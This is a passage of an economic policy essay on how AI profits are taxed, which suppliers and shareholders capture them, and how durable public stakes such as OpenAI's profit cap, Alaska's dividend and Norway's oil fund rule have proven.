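The American tax rate on company profits is 21%, but the large companies building AI pay a much lower rate. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that campaigns against corporate tax breaks, calculates their rates from their published accounts. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, and *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (Gardner, 2026) covers Meta alone. The Amazon figures come from Common Dreams' *Trump-GOP Law Slashes Amazon's Tax Bill by 87%*, and the figures for 706 large profitable companies come from ITEP.

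| Companies, 2025 | US profit | Federal income tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 706 large profitable companies | $1.88 trillion | About $196 billion | 10.4% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla | $315 billion | About $15 billion | 4.9% |
| Meta | $79 billion | About $2.8 billion | 3.5% |
| Amazon | $89.5 billion | About $1.2 billion | 1.3% |

These are the taxes that companies disclose to investors. IBTimes UK's *Over 100 Profitable Corporations, Including Tesla, Managed To Pay Zero* notes that final payments may differ. Amazon, for example, paid $2.8 billion in cash.

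The rates are low mainly because companies may deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company earns $100 billion before counting equipment, and spends $80 billion on chips that last five years. It reports a profit of $84 billion to investors, because its accounts spread the cost over five years. Its taxable profit is only $20 billion, so it pays $4.2 billion in tax, or 5% of the reported profit. If it then buys no equipment for four years and its earnings stay the same, it pays $21 billion in each of them. Over the five years it pays $88.2 billion, the same as if it had deducted the cost gradually.

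So much of the missing tax is only delayed, and Korinek and Lockwood's approximate tax on rents relies on the same immediate deduction. According to ITEP estimates reported in Money Talks News' *Your Tax Rate Is Higher Than Amazon's*, faster deductions for equipment and research saved the 706 companies at least $125 billion in 2025. Research credits, which the companies never pay back, saved another $22 billion. Seven Democratic senators have asked whether Meta claims such credits for building ordinary data centres, and Meta replies that the centres need real experimentation.

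A company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing tax, and the rate may have fallen by the time it pays. Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, so companies that had put off tax until then saved two fifths of it. A separate minimum tax of 15% should limit this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* expected it to reduce Meta's savings by $16 billion. But the minimum tax also allows fast deductions for equipment, and Meta still ended the year with a tax rate of 3.5%.

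The AI laboratories owe even less. Anthropic's operating losses from 2023 to June 2026 total about $12.3 billion, according to figures in Financial Express. American companies can use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. If Anthropic's losses for tax purposes are similar, it would owe tax on only $1.4 billion of a $7 billion profit, and the government would collect about $0.3 billion from a company worth over $1 trillion.

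Shareholders in such a company gain when its share price rises, and the government taxes that gain only when they sell. A founder whose shares cost him almost nothing and are now worth $10 billion would owe about $2.4 billion in federal tax if he sold them all. He can instead keep the shares until he dies and borrow against them to pay for his houses. The law then treats his heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price on the day he died, so they can sell without owing capital gains tax on the $10 billion gain. Estate tax may take up to 40%, though rich families use trusts to reduce it. Engineers, by contrast, usually pay income tax of up to 37% on shares from their employer as soon as they own them outright.

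Congress could close these gaps without mentioning AI. It could tax gains at death, treat large loans against shares as sales, and raise the minimum tax. An heir to a supermarket chain would face the same rules as an AI founder, which would answer the complaint about singling out one industry. wallstreet-online's *Rekordgewinne, null Steuern* puts the tax breaks of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at nearly $69 billion in 2025, or about $200 per American. That is more than the $118 a year that a 5% stake in six large AI companies would pay, although part of the $69 billion will reach the Treasury later. Congress did the opposite in 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Disney and Tesla Among 88 Major US Firms Paying Zero* reports that corporate income tax receipts fell by 14.7% that year.

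## Who owns the computing power and the shares

A tax on company profits collects from whichever companies make a profit, but a public fund has to hold particular assets, and the plans differ on which. Sam Altman's plan would take shares in the leading AI companies, while Senator Sanders's bill would also include companies that make chips or run data centres. Growiec and colleagues would spread the ownership of physical capital in general, because in their model its owners end up with nearly all the income. Which of these plans would share the gains depends on which companies collect the profits and who owns those companies.

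### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that it spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing power that quarter. If a law firm paid Anthropic $1 to check contracts in that period, roughly 30 cents of it went to suppliers of computing.

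Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, or 3 cents per dollar of revenue. The 11% margin quoted for the same quarter was an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs. One large cost was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations of shares to charity, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about 8 cents per dollar of revenue.

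If the law firm buys the same service through a cloud company, Anthropic still counts the whole dollar as revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a cut. Until 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales as revenue and did not pay for the computing. The same sale would therefore have added five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's, so their revenues are hard to compare.

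The suppliers' share of each dollar could grow. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, in the twelve months after September. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, so if sales stopped growing, it would owe its suppliers more than its customers paid. But sales grew 47% in the third quarter, and the company has plenty of cash.

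Cloud companies spend much of what they earn on more data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest, known as hyperscalers, at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It projects $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027.

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips. In its latest quarter, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or about 56 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, made about 40 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024.

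If half of the 30 cents was ultimately spent on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would make more than 8 cents from the law firm's dollar, while Anthropic would lose 3 cents. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic rents computing power mainly from Amazon and Google, which also design their own chips.

Nvidia's margin could shrink as those rivals improve, and building essential equipment has ruined companies before. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but the public kept using the cables. The owners of AI data centres may have less to salvage, because chips go out of date much faster than fibre.

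### Who owns the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations, so a million of the newest Google chips in its data count as 2.3 million H100s.

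OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, so this may be changing.

Ownership by country is less clear. All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies own at least 71% of the total. Epoch's estimate of Chinese companies' purchases leaves out smuggled chips. Most other buyers are grouped under "Other", which Epoch cannot break down fully. Epoch counts chips by owner rather than location, so those in a Microsoft data centre in Ireland count as Microsoft's.

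A public fund that held shares only in OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore own hardly any hardware. It would also miss much of AI's use, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to something other than the most advanced models. Meta and Google use AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and both credit it with recent growth in their advertising. If this use of AI added $50 billion to Meta's profits, the fund would receive none of it.

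Shares in Google, by contrast, cover a leading AI laboratory, a chip designer, a cloud business and a large stake in Anthropic. A combined company like this is also harder to tax selectively. Growiec and colleagues note in passing that owners of AI software could escape a tax on it by manipulating its price, which is easier to manipulate than the rent on equipment. Google could charge its own AI division more for chips, which would shift profit from software to hardware within the company.

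### Suppliers that own their customers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). At the same time, seven technology companies privately bought $26 billion of shares at the IPO price of $83. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from the chip designer AMD, $1 billion each from Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, and $500 million from TSMC. Zinner points out that five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, has offered to lend Anthropic money towards the rent and now owns shares.

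Critics call this circular financing. If Anthropic paid Nvidia's $10 billion to a cloud company that spent it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would report a profit of about $5.6 billion at its present margin, before any outside customer had paid for anything. In effect, Nvidia would have swapped chips for shares. That works out well if customers such as law firms and hospitals eventually pay for what the chips produce, but otherwise Nvidia loses a customer and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

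Some of the money came from earlier commitments. Google's purchase cut the amount that Anthropic could still request under an earlier agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's purchase counted towards its earlier promise of up to $5 billion.

Google and Amazon have much larger holdings from earlier deals. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $159 billion at the offer price, and Google owns 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Neither can vote in general shareholder decisions, and a contract caps Google's stake at 15%, as Fortune (2026) reports.

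These holdings let the two companies profit from Anthropic as shareholders as well as suppliers. Suppose that Anthropic one day keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit and pays Amazon and Google 40 cents for computing, and that they keep a quarter of that as profit. They would earn 10 cents as suppliers and have a claim on 5.6 cents as shareholders. A public fund with 5% of Anthropic would have a claim on 1 cent.

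### What insiders gained before the public could buy

American law generally limits private share sales to institutions and "accredited" investors, such as people who earn over $200,000 a year. In practice, even most of these investors could not have bought shares in Anthropic. The table uses the share prices Protos calculated for Anthropic's private funding rounds, adjusted for a later split of each share into ten.

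| Private round | Price per share | Gain per share at the $83 offer price | Value of $1,000 at the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $77.39 | $14,795 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $68.90 | $5,887 |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $57.09 | $3,203 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $24.10 | $1,409 |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. A day later the price was $88.91, so someone who bought at the opening and held on had lost 20% in two days. Of the rise in the share price between March 2025 and 20 November 2026, 93% came before the IPO.

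Not everyone could buy at $83, either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, and that bankers told them Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers. More than half of the institutions that bid received no shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the final public sale at 1.127 billion shares, which is about 8.5% of the company and slightly more than half of what Amazon owns.

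SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, went public in June. It raised $85.7 billion, and its shares, offered at $135, opened at $150. OpenAI raised $11 billion privately in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and does not plan to go public before 2027.

The early investors in Anthropic took a risk, and the table would look very different for an AI company that had failed. In April 2026 some insiders, including Dario Amodei, sold shares at $25.91, less than a third of the November price. They may have just wanted cash, but they would probably have waited if they had been sure the price would triple.

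Not all of the early gains went to very rich people. According to GIC (2026), the investors in May's round included Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which manage the savings of millions of ordinary customers. How much of the gain reached those customers depends on which funds held the shares.

### Who owns shares in general

Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares, so further gains will go to shareholders at large. The Federal Reserve estimates in its Distributional Financial Accounts that the richest 1% of American households held about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds in 2025. The next 9% held about 37%, and the poorer half held about 1%.

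If AI raised the value of these holdings by $10 trillion and everyone's portion stayed the same, households in the top 1% would gain an average of about $3.8 million each, and those in the poorer half about $1,500. These averages are based on about 133 million US households.

Index funds spread the gains a little further. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its customers own part of the leading AI companies without choosing them. Anthropic may qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that follow the index would then have to buy its shares at the market price. Their customers already owned some of Anthropic through Amazon and Google. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most big investors will own a bit of every large AI company in this way. But an index fund pays people in proportion to what they invest, and many Americans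 own no shares.

Pensions matter more for the middle class. The Federal Reserve's figures for shares leave out those held in workplace pension plans, which are spread more evenly across households. An engineer with her own retirement account gains directly when AI shares rise. A teacher whose pension depends on her final salary doesn't, because her pension stays the same and the rise lets her employer put less money into the fund. Someone who has never had a job with a pension gains nothing this way.

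The Tax Policy Center, a research group, estimated that foreigners owned about 40% of American company shares in 2019, counting the American subsidiaries of foreign firms. An American tax on AI profits would therefore take part of its revenue from foreign owners, such as Dutch pensioners and the Norwegian state, but pay all of the revenue to Americans.

### Will ownership decide everything?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue that who owns capital will matter far more once machines can do every job. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn better returns, so wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it.

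Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As the rich accumulated more tools, each tool earned less, workers' labor became more valuable, and wages rose. But robots that need no workers don't lose their value when there are many of them, so their owners could receive a growing share of income until they received nearly all of it.

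Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Wealth gaps are likely to widen if richer families earn higher returns. Suppose one family has $10 million growing at 8% a year, and another has $100,000 growing at 4%. After fifty years the first has $469 million and the second about $711,000, so the first family's wealth has risen from 100 times the second's to 660 times.

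Returns differ partly because many of the fastest-growing companies are private. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel argue that this is because the value of such companies increasingly lies in secret technology. A small investor who can't inspect it will offer less than a large one who can, so the company sells to the large one.

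The Anthropic rounds fit this explanation well. But Trammell and Patel's example of a company whose shares ordinary savers could not buy was xAI, and about half a year after they wrote, savers could buy into it through SpaceX. Companies that need $100 billion may have to go public, though by then much of their growth is over.

The poorer half of Americans also hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own home. A modest house in Kansas City plays no part in making robots or chips, so automation would add little to its value. A family's wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether it will share in AI's profits.

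Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would also tax large inheritances, help small investors pool their money and make it easier for companies to go public. They think redistribution would be easier because a government would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work, but also harder because robot factories could go anywhere.

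Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but argues that it need not approach 100%. It would do so only if people were no longer worth employing at anything, or if it stayed profitable to add more machines forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet. An investor who wants 5% a year from a robot that loses 10% of its value each year needs it to earn 15%. If next year's model makes the robot lose 40% instead, it has to earn 45%, and fewer robots will. Albrecht adds that while companies still need workers, a tax on capital leaves them with fewer machines to work with, which lowers their wages.

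This is a good argument against treating the extreme outcome as inevitable, but the argument for sharing ownership doesn't depend on that outcome. In the earlier example, if capital's share rose from 40% to 70%, a level Albrecht considers possible, the bottom 90%'s share of total income would fall from 40% to 25%. His point about wages is a reason to prefer a public stake that pays its part of new investment over an ordinary capital tax.

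Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. He also expects people to keep paying for other people's work. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, but workers found other jobs that nobody had imagined.

When machines make everything else, the labour share is the share of total spending that goes to human work. If people spend 5% of their income on live music, restaurants with human waiters and podcasts, wages will be 5% of income, and most people will need another source of income. Thompson's optimism is therefore justified only if people spend a large and perhaps rising share of their income on one another's work. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell points out that the labour share falls towards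 zero in every standard economic model if automation goes far enough. Machines that can do everything people do, and outnumber them, will generate more income in total than people, just as the rest of the world earns more than Italy.

Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people stay in control of far more capable machines and that courts still enforce property rights. They also leave out the possibility of AI systems owning property, in which case Zvi expects AI systems to end up with nearly all of it. If those problems somehow went away, he would not mind other people owning galaxies as long as everyone lived well, which he thinks a very small tax could ensure. He takes more seriously the worry that great wealth turns into political power, which a small tax would do nothing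 to prevent. The same worry is behind Cohen's limits on holdings.

### Countries without AI companies

For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whose output rose quickly once they got modern equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to end when machines can replace the workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly reflect how much capital each started with.

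Natural resources would help only a few, because they earn so little of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A country can host data centres without owning them. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, according to Marciniak, and projects already under contract could raise this to 31% by 2034. Ireland collects a lot of tax from American technology companies, but mainly because they book profits there, and most countries could not copy this.

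Singapore bought shares instead. Its state investment fund GIC co-led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, and its other state investor, Temasek, took part, as did MGX of Abu Dhabi. GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. That is over $1,200 for each Singaporean citizen, while Americans have no stake in the company through a federal fund.

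Singapore could do this because it was already rich. If a country with a national income of $100 billion spends 2% of it on foreign AI services, it would need $40 billion of shares yielding 5% a year to earn that $2 billion back. That is 40% of a year's income. Few poor countries could find that much money, and a government with unpaid nurses would struggle to defend spending it on American shares. A smaller holding bought gradually through a worldwide index fund is more realistic, though it would cover only part of the cost.

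Most plans for sharing the gains would pay only Americans. A windfall clause could reach other countries too, but a clause signed only by AI laboratories would pay nothing if the profits went to chip companies.

### What would show where the rents fall

Some of the uncertainty comes from figures that companies don't publish, and one of the most useful would be the hourly price of renting a chip. If hardware is the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, that price should stay well above the cost of providing the chip even after cloud companies have spent another trillion dollars. If it falls quickly, the cloud companies are building too much and their customers are benefiting.

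The useful life of a chip matters nearly as much. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for chips and rents them out for $30 a year after running costs. If the chips last five years, the company makes $50. If better chips make them worthless after three, it loses $10. The company has to guess the lifetime when it reports its first year's profit, so today's profit figures could be too high or too low.

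For AI laboratories, investors would need to see the cost of answering customers separately from the cost of training the next model. A laboratory that charged $1 for answers that cost it 40 cents would earn no rent if it also had to spend 70 cents on training to keep its customers. If it could cut its training budget for two years without losing customers, its rent would be large.

Cloud companies could report their AI business separately from storage and advertising, including what they charge their own AI divisions for chips. Competition between chip designers will provide evidence, without any new rules, about whether Nvidia's high profits will last. If Nvidia still keeps more than half of its revenue as profit after several years of serious competition from Google, Amazon and AMD, its position will probably last, and a public fund without shares in chip companies would miss much of the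 gain from AI.

It is also hard to trace who ultimately receives the profits. The Federal Reserve's accounts group households by wealth but do not record which companies those households own. Anthropic did not have to name most holders of less than 5% in its prospectus, so Amazon and Google were the only large outside investors it identified. Much of the rest belongs to funds that invest for university endowments, foreign states, pension savers and billionaires, and the funds do not have to publish each group's share.

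## Whether the arrangements last, and who controls them

A public fund that owned shares in every company profiting from AI might not keep them. Legislatures repeal taxes, boards rewrite company rules, and people who need cash sell what they own. Any plan for sharing the gains would have to last for decades, even as it cost its opponents more each year.

### The commitment problem

A promise is worth little if the person who made it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. Economists call this a commitment problem. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999) uses it to explain why rich elites in Europe gave poor people the vote. In its model, an elite faces a revolution during a war or a depression. It can calm people with money, but nothing makes it keep paying once the danger passes. The vote is a stronger offer because it lets the poor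 set taxes in later years too.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) sets out a simple version of the argument, illustrated here with invented numbers. A worker can earn 100 in the open economy, where the rulers can tax all of it, or 60 off the books, where they can seize half. The rulers may promise low taxes, but once the work is done they gain by taking everything, so workers stay off the books and keep 30. If workers revolt, they get whatever survives of the 100, so they will revolt if the fighting would destroy less than 70% of the economy. Rulers who expect this give them the vote instead. If a revolt would destroy more than that, the rulers stay in power and the country loses 40 per worker, though an enforceable promise on taxes would leave both sides better off.

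AI could push countries towards the second outcome. A strike by translators achieves nothing if a machine does their work, and a government with good surveillance and armed drones has less to fear from protesters. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that ordinary people's leverage came largely from industrialisation, which gathered workers in cities and made states depend on their taxes and military service. Historians disagree about how far those changes caused democracy, but a state that needs neither workers nor soldiers has less reason to bargain with its people.

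An AI company that gives up 5% of its shares also has no guarantee that a later Congress won't take 50%.

In *Automation and Repression* (2026), Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr model what owners would do as machines take over more tasks. Workers live on wages and owners on capital, and a successful revolt becomes more likely as capital's share of income rises. A state that acts for the owners can pay for public services, which workers would lose if they revolted, or for repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while the cost of keeping workers content rises with automation. As capital accumulates, the state therefore eventually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is so weak that a little spending on services is enough to prevent one.

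One version of the model starts with a democracy in which workers set the taxes. When nearly all income goes to capital, owners prefer a coup to any tax rate above 1 − (1 − p)(1 − R), where p is the chance that the new regime falls and R is the share of output that repression costs. If p is 5% and R is 20%, the limit is 24%, so owners would prefer a coup to the 30% capital tax in the earlier example. If AI surveillance lowered R to 10%, the limit would fall to 14.5%.

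These results come from a model that assumes owners act as a single group and workers own nothing. Millions of Americans hold shares through a pension or a retirement account, and they seem unlikely to back a coup to protect their dividends. Governments have also responded in both ways in the past. Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while the US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating workers.

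Acemoglu and Robinson thought land reform and education could make democracy more secure, because both are hard to reverse and leave voters with less reason to tax the rich heavily. Shares are the nearest modern equivalent of land. The benefits of education may be less durable than they were if AI makes many skills worthless. Radical reform can also provoke a coup if owners see it coming, and Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

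### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already raise most of their revenue without relying much on their citizens. Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse compares them with a future state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that does not need to tax its people gains little from educating them.

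Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would still protect people once states have AI, because the state could spot and crush nearly any uprising.

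Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its citizens, but it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy long before it found any. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. For AI, this suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter more than where the money comes from.

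*Position* (2026), a paper that supports a token tax, uses the same comparison to argue that governments must pass the tax before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It weakens its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong. Passing the tax early also helps only if it is hard to repeal later.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute, as a substitute for the power to strike. Nobody else could switch on that portion or lease it out. If enough people refused to use their keys, part of the economy would stop. But somebody has to build chips that work only with the keys, and whoever guards the data centre could replace those chips.

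### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise to share the profits from AI, and it lasted less than seven years. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that limited what investors and staff could earn, with anything above the limit going to the nonprofit that controlled it. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money.

OpenAI's profit cap began to loosen before anyone reached it. According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a 100-fold cap into a 620-fold one after ten years. In May 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Investors were also pressing for change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have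 cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that the foundation would first spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society against AI risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that he gave no deadline. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 26% would be worth $325 billion, although later share sales may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

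Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the capped claims of investors and staff had added up to $1 trillion, then at a company value of $1.25 trillion the cap would have given the foundation $250 billion, which is less than its 26% stake is worth. At $5 trillion, the cap would have given it $4 trillion, while the stake gives it $1.3 trillion. The change therefore costs the public most if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the cap was meant for. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real figures, because the company negotiated the caps investor by investor. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi argues that the loss was enormous and doubts that OpenAI will honour the warrant.

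The nonprofit would have lost more without two state officials. OpenAI first proposed to end its control of the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in this case means all of humanity, and she and her Californian colleague objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The foundation's power comes from a special Class N share that is separate from its 26%, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) explains. (Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes.)

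Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not run without its researchers. If AI systems did the research, a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, but the staff would also lose their power to resist a bad decision.

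### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. A formula tied to the fund's earnings set the amount until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend money during a budget crisis. Lawmakers have chosen the amount each year since. The formula is still in state law, but lawmakers do not have to follow it.

| Year | Dividend paid | Estimated dividend under the formula |
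|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,900 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,900 |

The estimates come from Alaska Public Media (2017), the Juneau Empire and Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*. The last two rely on the governor's proposals. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

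The governor's budget for the 2026 fiscal year put the cost of paying the full formula dividend at $2.58 billion, when the state expected only $2.40 billion of unrestricted revenue, according to NASBO, an association of state budget officers. Alaska has no income tax, so cutting the dividend was the easier way to pay for schools and roads, but it was also the harshest on the poor. The 2017 cut cost a family of four $5,000, which was 17% of an income of $30,000 but under 2% of an income of $300,000.

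Alaskans tried to defend the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature still paid less. The fund has fared better than the dividend because the state constitution forbids lawmakers to spend its principal, the money built up from oil revenue, though they may spend the earnings as they like.

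Alaska's dividend achieved much of what its supporters hoped. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated that the payments kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty. These studies concern payments of one or two thousand dollars, so they provide little evidence about the effects of an income large enough to replace a wage.

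### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 the government has aimed to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. In 2017 the government tightened this limit on its own spending by lowering its estimate of that return from 4% to 3%, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*.

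Governments have not kept to the rule every year. Spending ran above 4% for several years soon after the rule began, when share prices had fallen. During the pandemic, the government planned to withdraw about 4% of the fund in 2020, which Daily Sabah (2020) reported as the first breach in over a decade. It spent 3.6% in 2021 and planned to spend 2.6% in 2022, according to the pensions magazine IPE. The 2025 budget proposed 2.5%. The rule allows for bad years, so these breaches matter less than the later fall in spending to below 3%.

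The budget is under more pressure than the percentage suggests. The fund has grown so fast that 2.5% of it came to 460 billion kroner, or 10.9% of the output of Norway's economy outside oil and shipping. If the fund lost a third of its value, the same spending would equal 3.75% of the fund, and the government would have to make sudden cuts or break the rule. The IMF (2025) thinks the rule has served Norway well but needs strengthening.

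Norway's parliament could abandon the rule with an ordinary vote. The rule survives partly because the main parties support it and because Norwegians receive the money through public services, rather than as monthly cheques that a rival party could promise to double. The state still collects most of its revenue from people and businesses outside the oil industry.

### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

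Russia tried to create millions of owners in under two years. From October 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies by the middle of 1994. Vouchers were never worth more than a few tens of dollars, and many people sold them for cash as inflation destroyed their savings. Most companies chose a scheme that let their managers and workers buy 51% of the shares cheaply. By 1994 these insiders held roughly two thirds of the shares in privatised companies. Workers rarely voted against the managers who could dismiss them, and some managers kept the list of shareholders and could strike people off it.

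Russia privatized its most valuable companies differently. In 1995 a few banks lent the government money against its remaining shares in oil and metals companies, and kept the shares when it did not repay. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by 2003, 22 business groups accounted for about 40% of sales in the industries they studied. Vouchers therefore did not create most of the oligarchs' wealth, but they left no large body of citizen shareholders to object. The oligarchs' ownership was not secure either. The state jailed the main owner of the oil company Yukos and took over its largest oilfields in 2004.

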